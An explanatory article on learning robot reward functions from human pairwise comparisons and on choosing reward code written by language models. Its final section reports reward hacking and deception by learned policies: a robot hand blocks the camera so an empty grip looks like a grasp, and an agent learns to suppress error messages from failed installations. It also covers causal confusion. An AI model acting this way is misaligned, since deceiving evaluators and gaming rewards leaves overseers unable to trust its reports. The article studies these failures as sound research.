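# Learning robot rewards from human comparisons, and using them to choose reward code written by language models

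## Rewards, trajectories and pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program called the reward function returns a number for each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total over time. In robotics, an expert has usually had to write the reward function by hand, which is hard to do well. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal.

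Two methods can take some of this work off the expert. In the first, people watch pairs of recorded behaviours and pick the better one, and a neural network learns from their choices to score behaviour. In the second, a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text that can write prose and code) writes the reward function from a description of the task. The model can write sixteen versions as easily as one. Somebody then has to choose among them, often without a trusted score, and comparisons can help with that choice too.

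### One robot, one cube

A simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube from the table in front of it and lift the cube by 0.2 metres. This is one of several tasks that *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used to test reward functions written by GPT-4.

At each time step, the simulator outputs a state, which includes the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and the positions of the gripper and the cube. The robot then takes an action, here seven numbers between −1 and 1 that control how the gripper moves, turns and closes. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions, and training changes that network. An episode is one attempt at the task. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

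The reward function $R$ takes the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ and gives a number. Summing those numbers along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Most learning algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The plain sum is enough for what follows.

The obvious reward for this task is 1 when the cube is 0.2 metres up and 0 otherwise. The trouble is that an untrained policy waves the arm about and almost never lifts anything, so it collects a long run of zeros, and zeros carry no information about which movements came closest. Designers therefore add terms for the intermediate steps, which makes the reward "dense" or "shaped". Language models tend to do the same, and the result is usually a weighted sum. Here is a five-line example, simplified from one that GPT-4 wrote for this task:

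```python
def reward(gripper, cube, target_height, grasped):
    reach = -distance(gripper, cube)
    lift = -abs(cube.height - target_height)
    hold = 1.0 if grasped else 0.0
    return 0.4 * reach + 0.4 * lift + 0.2 * hold
```

GPT-4's original uses the same three weights and adds a small bonus for height above the target and a small penalty for large actions. With the short version, a gripper hovering 10 centimetres from a cube on the table gets −0.12 per step. Gripping the cube where it lies gives 0.12, and holding it at the target height gives 0.20.

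### The reward and the benchmark score

Suppose two policies each run for 100 steps. The first grips the cube immediately but never lifts it, and gets a return of 12. The second hovers for 50 steps, then quickly lifts the cube and holds it at the target for the rest of the run, and gets a return of about 4. Anyone who wanted the cube lifted would prefer the second policy, but the reward function ranks the first one higher.

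The function correctly gives the ideal policy the highest return, near 20 for gripping and lifting straight away. But it ranks the imperfect policies in the wrong order, which matters because training passes through them and sometimes gets stuck at one.

So the designer needs a measure separate from the reward to judge the trained policy. This is the benchmark score, or fitness, written $F$. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-design methods, the robot must lift a similar cube and hold it at the target height for two seconds. If it succeeds in eight of ten test episodes, $F = 0.8$. $F$ is a single number for a finished policy, and it can be as coarse as a success rate because the learning algorithm gets its step-by-step feedback from $R$.

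Simulated tasks often come with a reward function written by an expert, called the reference reward. It too is a training signal and therefore distinct from $F$, though experts tend to write theirs more carefully. The reference reward for the cube task counts lifting only once the gripper is holding the cube, and it adds a success bonus only if the cube is high enough and the arm is almost still.

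The distinction between reward and fitness goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who drew on evolution and animal motivation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. In one experiment, a simulated agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness increases by one for each time step when it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness an agent accumulated while learning with each one.

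The best reward penalised thirst, as did every other reward that beat the best hunger-only reward. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. A small one (0.04) worked best, while some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent no longer ate often enough. The definition of fitness doesn't include water, so a designer who copied it into the reward would have ended up with a worse agent.

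Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) state in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent has limited ability to achieve its goals, its designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

This leads to the reward design problem, which most of the later work takes as its starting point:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

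Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, such as everything a language model might write for the task. $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, and $F$ scores that policy. We take an expectation because the same reward can produce different policies on different runs. Singh and colleagues averaged over a range of environments. In the robot case, the task usually stays fixed and the average is over randomness in training, such as the network's starting weights and the cube's starting position.

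The problem is hard in practice because the formula includes $\mathcal{A}$. Evaluating a single reward function therefore requires training a policy with it. For the group of simulated tasks that includes the cube, Xie and colleagues report that this takes between half an hour and ten hours per policy. A reward is also only good relative to a training procedure, so a different $R$ might be best with a different learning algorithm.

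The other is that $F$ may not exist in usable form. Counting lifted cubes is easy, but it is much less clear how to measure good sportsmanship in a motor race. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which uses a racing video game, therefore assumes that $F$ is unavailable during the search for a reward. The paper notes that writing a fitness measure can be as hard as writing the reward, and that $F$ may rest on expert human judgment, which is too expensive to consult for every candidate.

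### From choices to numbers

Someone who cannot write down $F$ can often still say which of two videos looks better. To use such answers, a learning system needs a rule connecting numerical scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Applied to two segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

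$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

When two segments have equal returns, the probability that the first is preferred is one half, and it rises towards 1 as the first segment's return increases relative to the second's. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely the stronger player is to win.

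Suppose the two segments have returns of 2.0 and 1.0. Then $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, so the probability that a person chooses the first segment is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Under this model, the remaining 27% of choices reflect ordinary human inconsistency.

The formula also works in reverse. If the choices are known and the scores are not, one can look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss:

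$$\ell = -\big[\mu \log P + (1 - \mu)\log(1 - P)\big]$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability above, and $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called it a tie. In the example, a person who agrees with the prediction produces a loss of −log 0.73 = 0.31. One who picks the other segment produces −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training adds up the loss over all the recorded comparisons and changes the scores to reduce the total.

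Surprising answers change the scores more. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $G_1 - G_2$ is $1 - P = 0.27$ in magnitude when the person agrees with the prediction and $P = 0.73$ when they disagree, so the unexpected answer moves the gap about 2.7 times as strongly and in the opposite direction. When the scores already predict a choice with near certainty, an answer confirming it changes them very little.

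Only the difference between the returns appears in the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. If both segments have $k$ steps, both returns go up by $kc$, and the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{G_1 + kc}}{e^{G_1 + kc} + e^{G_2 + kc}} = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}}$$

With 25 steps and $c = 0.1$, returns of 2.0 and 1.0 become 4.5 and 3.5, and the probability is still 0.73. Comparisons between equally long segments therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, however many are collected. Doubling every reward, however, increases the gap from 1.0 to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88, so the comparisons do provide some information about scale, which reflects how consistently people choose.

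The cancellation fails when the segments differ in length. If the first segment has 30 steps and the second has 20, the same constant adds 3.0 to one return and 2.0 to the other, and the probability rises to 0.88 only because the first segment is longer. Averaging the reward per step instead of summing it removes the problem. Ma and colleagues do this in their Gran Turismo work because their recordings vary in length.

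Adding a constant to every reward can affect how an agent learns even when it doesn't affect the comparisons. In the hunger and thirst experiment, Singh and colleagues found that even the best rewards did very badly if they were limited to zero when the agent was hungry and a positive value when it was fed. Allowing a negative value for hunger helped, although this only shifts and rescales the same reward. They attributed the improvement to exploration, because the agent's value estimates started close to zero and negative rewards for hunger made untried actions look better than those it had tried. Systems that learn rewards from comparisons commonly set the zero point by convention, for example by shifting the scores so that they average zero.

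### Three places for a preference

The oldest of the three uses is to learn the reward itself from preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written $R$ with a neural network, fitted it to human choices between short clips using the loss above, and trained the policy on the network's output. Such a network is called a reward model, and also a learned proxy reward when it stands in for what people want. This method has no reward code to read, and the human choices affect the reward the robot gets at every step.

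People can also rank policies by preference after training. A language model writes several candidate rewards, the system trains one policy under each, and people compare videos of the results. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), each round has six candidates, and a person picks the best and worst videos. The person doesn't have to look at the code, and their judgment replaces $F$ in the reward design problem. If a system fits Bradley–Terry scores at this stage, each score applies to a whole policy and is not a sum over time steps. Training takes most of the time and compute, since all six policies must be trained before anyone can compare them.

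Finally, preferences can test reward code before any training. The system runs the candidate code on stored trajectories that people have already compared, computes each return and checks whether the returns rank the trajectories as people did. The two cube policies above would make a good test pair. People prefer the late lift, but the five-line function gives it 4 and the other policy 12, so it fails on that pair. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) call their version of this check Trajectory Preference Evaluation in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it as requiring a new reward to score stored successes above stored failures before the system trains a policy on it. Ma and colleagues use a similar filter in Gran Turismo.

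Running reward code on old recordings takes very little time compared with hours of training, but the test can reject a usable reward or accept a bad one. The filter could discard the five-line function even though a good enough learning algorithm might still learn to lift the cube from it, since lifting at once has the highest return. A reward can also rank every stored trajectory correctly and still lead the robot to unwanted behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

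## Training a reward model on human comparisons

Researchers had fitted rewards to human comparisons before 2017, but only on small problems. Christiano and colleagues trace their basic approach to papers that Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014. The systems in those papers had about four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the reward was a weighted sum of features that an engineer had picked by hand. Such a reward has few weights to estimate, so it needs few comparisons, but it can't depend on anything the engineer left out. Other researchers, including Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), looked for the most useful comparisons to ask for.

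Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-picked features and used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, which let them train robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

### How the 2017 system works

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the policy's trajectories and shows them to a person as film clips, each one to two seconds long.
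3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. Their instructions were short. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height.

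The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system normalises their outputs and averages them. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person next, it draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, predicts the person's choice with each network, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of winning, the system picks that pair over one where they give 70%, 70% and 60%. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

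People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley–Terry formula makes no room for this, because the probability it gives the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap in returns grows. The 2017 system therefore assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which turns the predicted probability $P$ into

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

Suppose the returns differ by 5 and the person picks the lower-scoring clip by mistake. Under the plain formula, that choice has a probability of 0.007 and the loss is 5.0. With the allowance, the probability is 0.056 and the loss is 2.9. The slope of the loss falls more sharply, from 0.99 to 0.11, so the mistake has about a ninth as much effect on the scores. The allowance equally weakens the effect of a genuine preference that contradicts a badly wrong reward model.

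The system also shifts the predicted rewards so they average zero and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari games. The smaller value let the team keep the learning settings they used with the games' real rewards.

People keep getting new questions while the policy trains, but at a falling rate. In a test where people answered all the questions at the start, the results were poor. The early clips show only the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy, so the reward model captures only part of what matters. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies were very long.

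### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the policy, and used it to measure the result. They also removed hints about the reward. The standard robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters, so they replaced those endings with a penalty that the policy had to learn about. On Atari, they blacked out the score. Alongside the human labels, they ran a simulated teacher, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward.

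On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, although their training runs were less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true one. The paper's tentative explanation is that the reward model rewards any behaviour that usually comes before high reward, so the policy gets useful feedback sooner. The penalty for thirst in Singh and colleagues' grid world helped in much the same way.

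Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant, where they did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. The comparison between human and simulated labels is fairly rough, since each human result is a single run and one of the authors labelled two of the eight tasks.

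The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Policies trained on simulated labels came close to those trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 comparisons, but never matched them in Breakout and Space Invaders. On Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

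On the robot tasks, comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames for the same number of answers. It also worked much better than training the reward model to predict each clip's total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much in those tasks. On Atari, where the team limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither comparisons nor total rewards were consistently better as labels.

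Some behaviours had no existing reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and the Enduro car learned to stay level with the traffic with about 1,300. The authors gave these labels themselves and present the results as videos, so there are no success rates to compare with later work.

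"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for each run cost about $25.

### Getting more from each label

At the start of training, many comparisons go to waste. An untrained policy flails, and two clips of flailing give a person little to choose between. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, have the policy explore before anyone labels anything. For the first 10,000 steps it trains on a reward for novelty:

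$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all stored states. The reward is high when the robot's position or posture is unlike those it has tried before. As a result, the first clips a person sees show a range of distinct movements.

PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. Some learning algorithms, called off-policy, store every step the robot takes and train on it many times. They need much less simulation, but each stored reward comes from the reward model at the time of the step and becomes outdated when the model is trained on new answers. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. PEBBLE instead recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. In a test on a four-legged walking robot, this relabelling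 improved the results considerably, and the early exploration improved them further.

On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 answers it performed worse than that algorithm did with the true reward. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation problems.

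The authors then made the comparisons themselves and taught the Hopper to backflip with 50 of them, against 900 in 2017. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because the labellers in both cases were researchers who knew the system well and neither team measured how reliably the robot flipped. Another of their trials shows that human comparisons can help even when a reward already exists. A two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score using only one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to walk on both.

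*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) further reduces the number of human labels needed by adding two techniques from image recognition to PEBBLE. In the first, the reward model labels pairs that no person has labelled. The system keeps one of these pseudo-labels only if the predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks, which corresponds to a gap of at least 4.6 or 6.9 between the two segments' predicted returns. Unlabelled pairs are plentiful because they come from the robot's stored experience. The second technique cuts a random shorter stretch out of each segment and keeps the original label. Both stretches are the same length, to avoid the bias towards longer segments.

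SURF needed 400 comparisons to match training on the true reward in a window-opening task, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF matched true-reward training on four of six Meta-World tasks, and its advantage on a walking task was greatest with only 50 or 100 labels. But neither pseudo-labeling nor cropping adds information about what the teacher wants. If the reward model is confident but wrong, its pseudo-labels reinforce the error, and cropping a clip may remove the moment that determined the original choice. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the underlying labels were always correct because a program generated them from the true reward.

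### Teachers who make mistakes

People are less reliable than that program. To find out how much this matters, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated teachers with human failings. The teachers choose between segments of $H$ steps according to a modified Bradley–Terry rule:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

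The constant $\beta$ sets how consistently the teacher prefers the better segment. At zero the choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher approaches perfect consistency. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the end of the clip counts for more than the beginning. The benchmark starts from a perfect teacher and changes one thing at a time:

- The noisy teacher has $\beta = 1$, so it often picks the worse segment when the two are close.
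- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$. Something that happens ten steps before the end of the clip counts about a third as much as the last step.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if neither segment reaches a minimum return.
- The tying teacher calls a draw if the two returns are close.

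Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, and both often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. So an error rate of one in ten can be enough to make the methods do badly. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for about half that rate, since half of the random answers in their model are right by chance.

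On the four-legged robot, the skipping and tying teachers produced better policies than the perfect one. The perfect teacher always picks a winner, even when the difference is trivial, and that answer counts as much as any other in training the reward model. That may be why leaving such pairs out, or marking them as ties, helped. The result also supports giving human labellers a tie button, as the 2017 interface did.

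### Correcting a rough reward

PEBBLE and SURF still start with a reward model that contains nothing about the task, and Yu and colleagues name this blank start as a reason why preference learning can be so inefficient. Yet an engineer or a language model can usually write a rough reward in a few minutes. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a reward, which they call the prior, and use the comparisons only to learn a correction:

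$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

The prior $r^0$ stays fixed, and $r'$ is a neural network with an output between −1 and 1. The usual Bradley–Terry loss takes their sum, $r^0 + r'$, as the reward.

A learned correction could fix the five-line function for the cube task, which ranked gripping without lifting (a return of 12) above a late lift (about 4). If the network learned to subtract 0.1 at each step in which a gripped cube is still on the table, the return of 12 would drop to 2 and the late lift would rank higher. The terms for reaching and lifting would remain, so the robot would still have guidance from the first step of training.

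Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior. The first was a simple hand-written formula, such as the negative distance from gripper to object to goal. The second was code written by GPT-5. They sampled five candidates and kept the one that ran best. The third was a reward model fitted to 50 demonstrations. Across eight simulated tasks, all three versions learned faster than PEBBLE. GPT-5's code was the best prior on the robot-arm tasks that gave the policy exact positions, but it led to slower learning than the hand-written formula on locomotion.

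In the tests, policies succeeded at most 60% of the time with the prior alone and 100% of the time with the correction added. The method also reached 100% with a prior whose sign was reversed, because the network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour. The more familiar approach, training a single network on demonstrations and then on comparisons, plateaued at 20% on a button-pressing task where the added correction reached 100%.

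A prior also makes wrong answers less damaging. These are success rates on the button-pressing task, in per cent:

| Reward used in training | Noisy teacher | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Learned from comparisons alone | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written prior plus correction | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 prior plus correction | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
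| Demonstration prior plus correction | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The results in the noisy-teacher column use methods built on PEBBLE, while those in the other two columns build on a different preference method, Meta-Reward-Net, so the drop from 71.8 to 16.0 reflects a change of method as well as of teacher. Comparisons within each column are fair. When 10% of the answers are wrong, the policy works with a decent prior and mostly fails without one. At 15%, none of the preference-based versions reaches half.

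In a test, five volunteers answered 400 queries about opening a window. The version with a prior learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. However, the interface displayed each segment's total reward above the clip as a "soft reference", so the volunteers' labels were probably more accurate than they would have been from the clips alone.

The team also moved policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm. After 800,000 training steps, the version with a prior succeeded in 95% of attempts to pick up a block and carry it to a target, while PEBBLE's policy never succeeded. On the easier task of pushing a block, the version with a prior succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE's policy in 90%. Simulated teachers supplied the labels for all of these policies.

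### Replacing the people who compare

If labels are the bottleneck, a language model could supply them. In *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a person describes the desired behaviour in words, and a language model compares raw recordings of states and actions according to that description. These comparisons train a preference predictor, which guides the policy, and both keep updating as the robot learns. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses feedback from a language model.

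Jian and colleagues tested LAPP on four-legged robots and on dexterous manipulation. They report fine control over gait and rhythm, and a quadruped that does backflips, which they describe as out of reach for standard rewards written by hand or by a language model. These results compare LAPP with reward code, so they do not establish that a language model's labels are as good as a person's. A person watching a clip may notice that a movement looks awkward or unsafe, whereas the language model works from numbers such as joint positions and can apply only the description it received.

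Each reward model above serves one task, so a new task requires new comparisons. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train one model to reward many robots on many tasks. They start from a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, which takes in images and text. Given a video and a written instruction, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame.

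The usual way to train such a model is to label the frames of a successful demonstration by elapsed time, so that the halfway frame counts as 50% progress. Failed attempts don't fit this scheme. A robot may carry a marker most of the way to the pen holder and then drop it, and the time on the clock gives no indication of how much progress remains. Comparisons let the team use those recordings anyway. Their dataset contains more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures, and they generate the pairs automatically in three ways:

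- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same instruction.
- A video of the right task beats a video of a different one.
- A demonstration played forwards beats a copy in which part of the action runs backwards.

No person judges these pairs, although the first kind relies on existing records of which attempts succeeded. Robometer predicts the preferred video with a separate output, whereas the 2017 system derived the preference from a difference in returns. Learning to compare therefore affects Robometer's rewards only through the layers that the outputs share.

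The effect is still large. The team collected 976 new trajectories at three institutions and checked whether the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They used Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. A version trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, those scores would mean the model ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. RoboReward-4B, the strongest competing model on this test, scored 0.50.

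A more common measure, which checks whether predicted progress rises steadily during successful videos, shows little of this improvement. The progress-only version scored 0.93 out of 1 on it, and the full model scored 0.94. A reward model can predict progress almost perfectly in successful attempts and still give failures too much credit. This matters in reinforcement learning because a robot that is still learning fails most of the time.

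Liang and colleagues found the same weakness when they used the models to train a physical robot arm. They began with a general-purpose policy that succeeded at a task 20% of the time. Within 45 minutes of practice, Robometer's rewards raised its success rate to 85%, and RoboReward's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from only 20 test attempts, so the percentages are uncertain, but on the two-stage task the arm succeeded 14 times with Robometer and 4 times with RoboReward.

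## How rewards learned from comparisons go wrong

A reward model such as RoboReward is the learning algorithm's only source of information about what people want, so the robot learns from the model's errors as well as its correct judgments. Those errors can come from what the person making the comparisons could see, the features the network learned, the formula that connects choices to scores, or gaps in the recordings.

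### A hand in front of the camera

In one of the 2017 experiments, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the policy learned to block the camera's view of the object with the hand, which looked like a grasp although the hand held nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, attributes the trick to the evaluators' single viewpoint. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene so that people could estimate depth, which fixed this particular problem.

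Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a theory of such cases. They assume that a person sees only an observation $O(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$, forms a belief $B$ about what might really have happened, and compares the returns they expect under that belief. If the system ignores this and fits the usual Bradley–Terry model, it learns the apparent return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

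Suppose a real grasp is worth 10, a fake one is worth 0, and the two look identical on screen. A person who thinks there is a 70% chance that the grasp is real values the clip at 7. The reward model therefore learns a return of 7 for both behaviours, and the policy learns whichever is easier.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy trained on how its behavior looks to people can be worse than an optimal one. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because people overestimate its return more than they overestimate the optimal policy's. In overjustification, the policy gives up some true return so that people underestimate its return less. They prove that if the same state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't optimal must do at least one of these, compared with any optimal policy that doesn't look best.

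Their examples involve a software agent whose user sees only a log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages, and it learns to hide failed installations if the user isn't suspicious enough when the log shows no message. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the user doubts that a missing message means success, the agent learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want to read.

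One remedy is to include the person's belief in the model of their choices. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the optimal policy, while the version that accounted for the belief found it three times. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck. The tests also gave the system the exact belief, and a real person's exact belief would be hard to obtain.

If two outcomes always look the same, we can learn only a weighted average of their values from the comparisons, even if we know exactly what the evaluator believes. In the grasping task, the white lines worked by making the two outcomes look different. A second camera could do the same.

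### Accurate predictions and a poor policy

A reward model can also fail when the person sees everything and never makes a mistake. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a simulated teacher that labelled every comparison correctly. They recorded 324 trajectories from an expert policy with random actions mixed in, and the teacher compared every pair, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. They then tested the reward model on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories and trained a policy on its output.

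| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learning algorithm found behaviour that the learned reward rated very highly, so it didn't cause the poor policies. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave an average return of 277 to the policy trained on it, but only 124 to the better policy trained on the true reward.

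In the feeding task, the robot should bring the spoon to the mouth, but the learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved in one direction. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. In simplified form, the true reward is $-|x|$ and the learned reward is $x$. These are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, so they agree on every comparison in which it stays there. For example, both are −10 at 10 centimetres in front of the mouth. At 10 centimetres behind it, the true reward is still −10, but the learned reward is +10.

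Nearly all the recorded trajectories, including those in the test set, approached from the front, so the test was very unlikely to expose the error. The policy, however, could move the spoon past the person's head. A learned reward can therefore have high accuracy and still produce a poor policy, because accuracy is measured on recorded behaviour and training leads the policy to behave differently.

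The reaching task went wrong in a similar way. In the recordings, arm speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect on the comparisons, but the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it much faster than in any recording. At those speeds, even the small weight produced a large reward.

Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network relies on something that accompanies good behaviour without making it good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a related example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

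Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the network greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misused input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward does depend on. Removing too many inputs can also be harmful. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model received no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

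More comparisons raised feeding success from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but scratching success never rose above 2%. The scratching policy improved substantially only when the team gave the network an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly.

Two other remedies failed. The team trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and penalised the policy for it, but the policy apparently exploited that network's errors too and performed even worse. They also ran 50 rounds of adding trajectories from the current policy, labelling new comparisons and continuing training. The reward model remained accurate on the test set, but the policy still performed poorly. This preliminary test suggests that collecting comparisons throughout training, which helped in the 2017 experiments, isn't always enough.

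Accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward model to use. With noisy labels, models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

### When people judge by regret

The Bradley–Terry formula used so far assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. But a clip may last only a second or two, and people also care about what is about to happen. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions.

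Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that can still be obtained from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The two models of choice are then

$$P_{\text{sum}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2))}}$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

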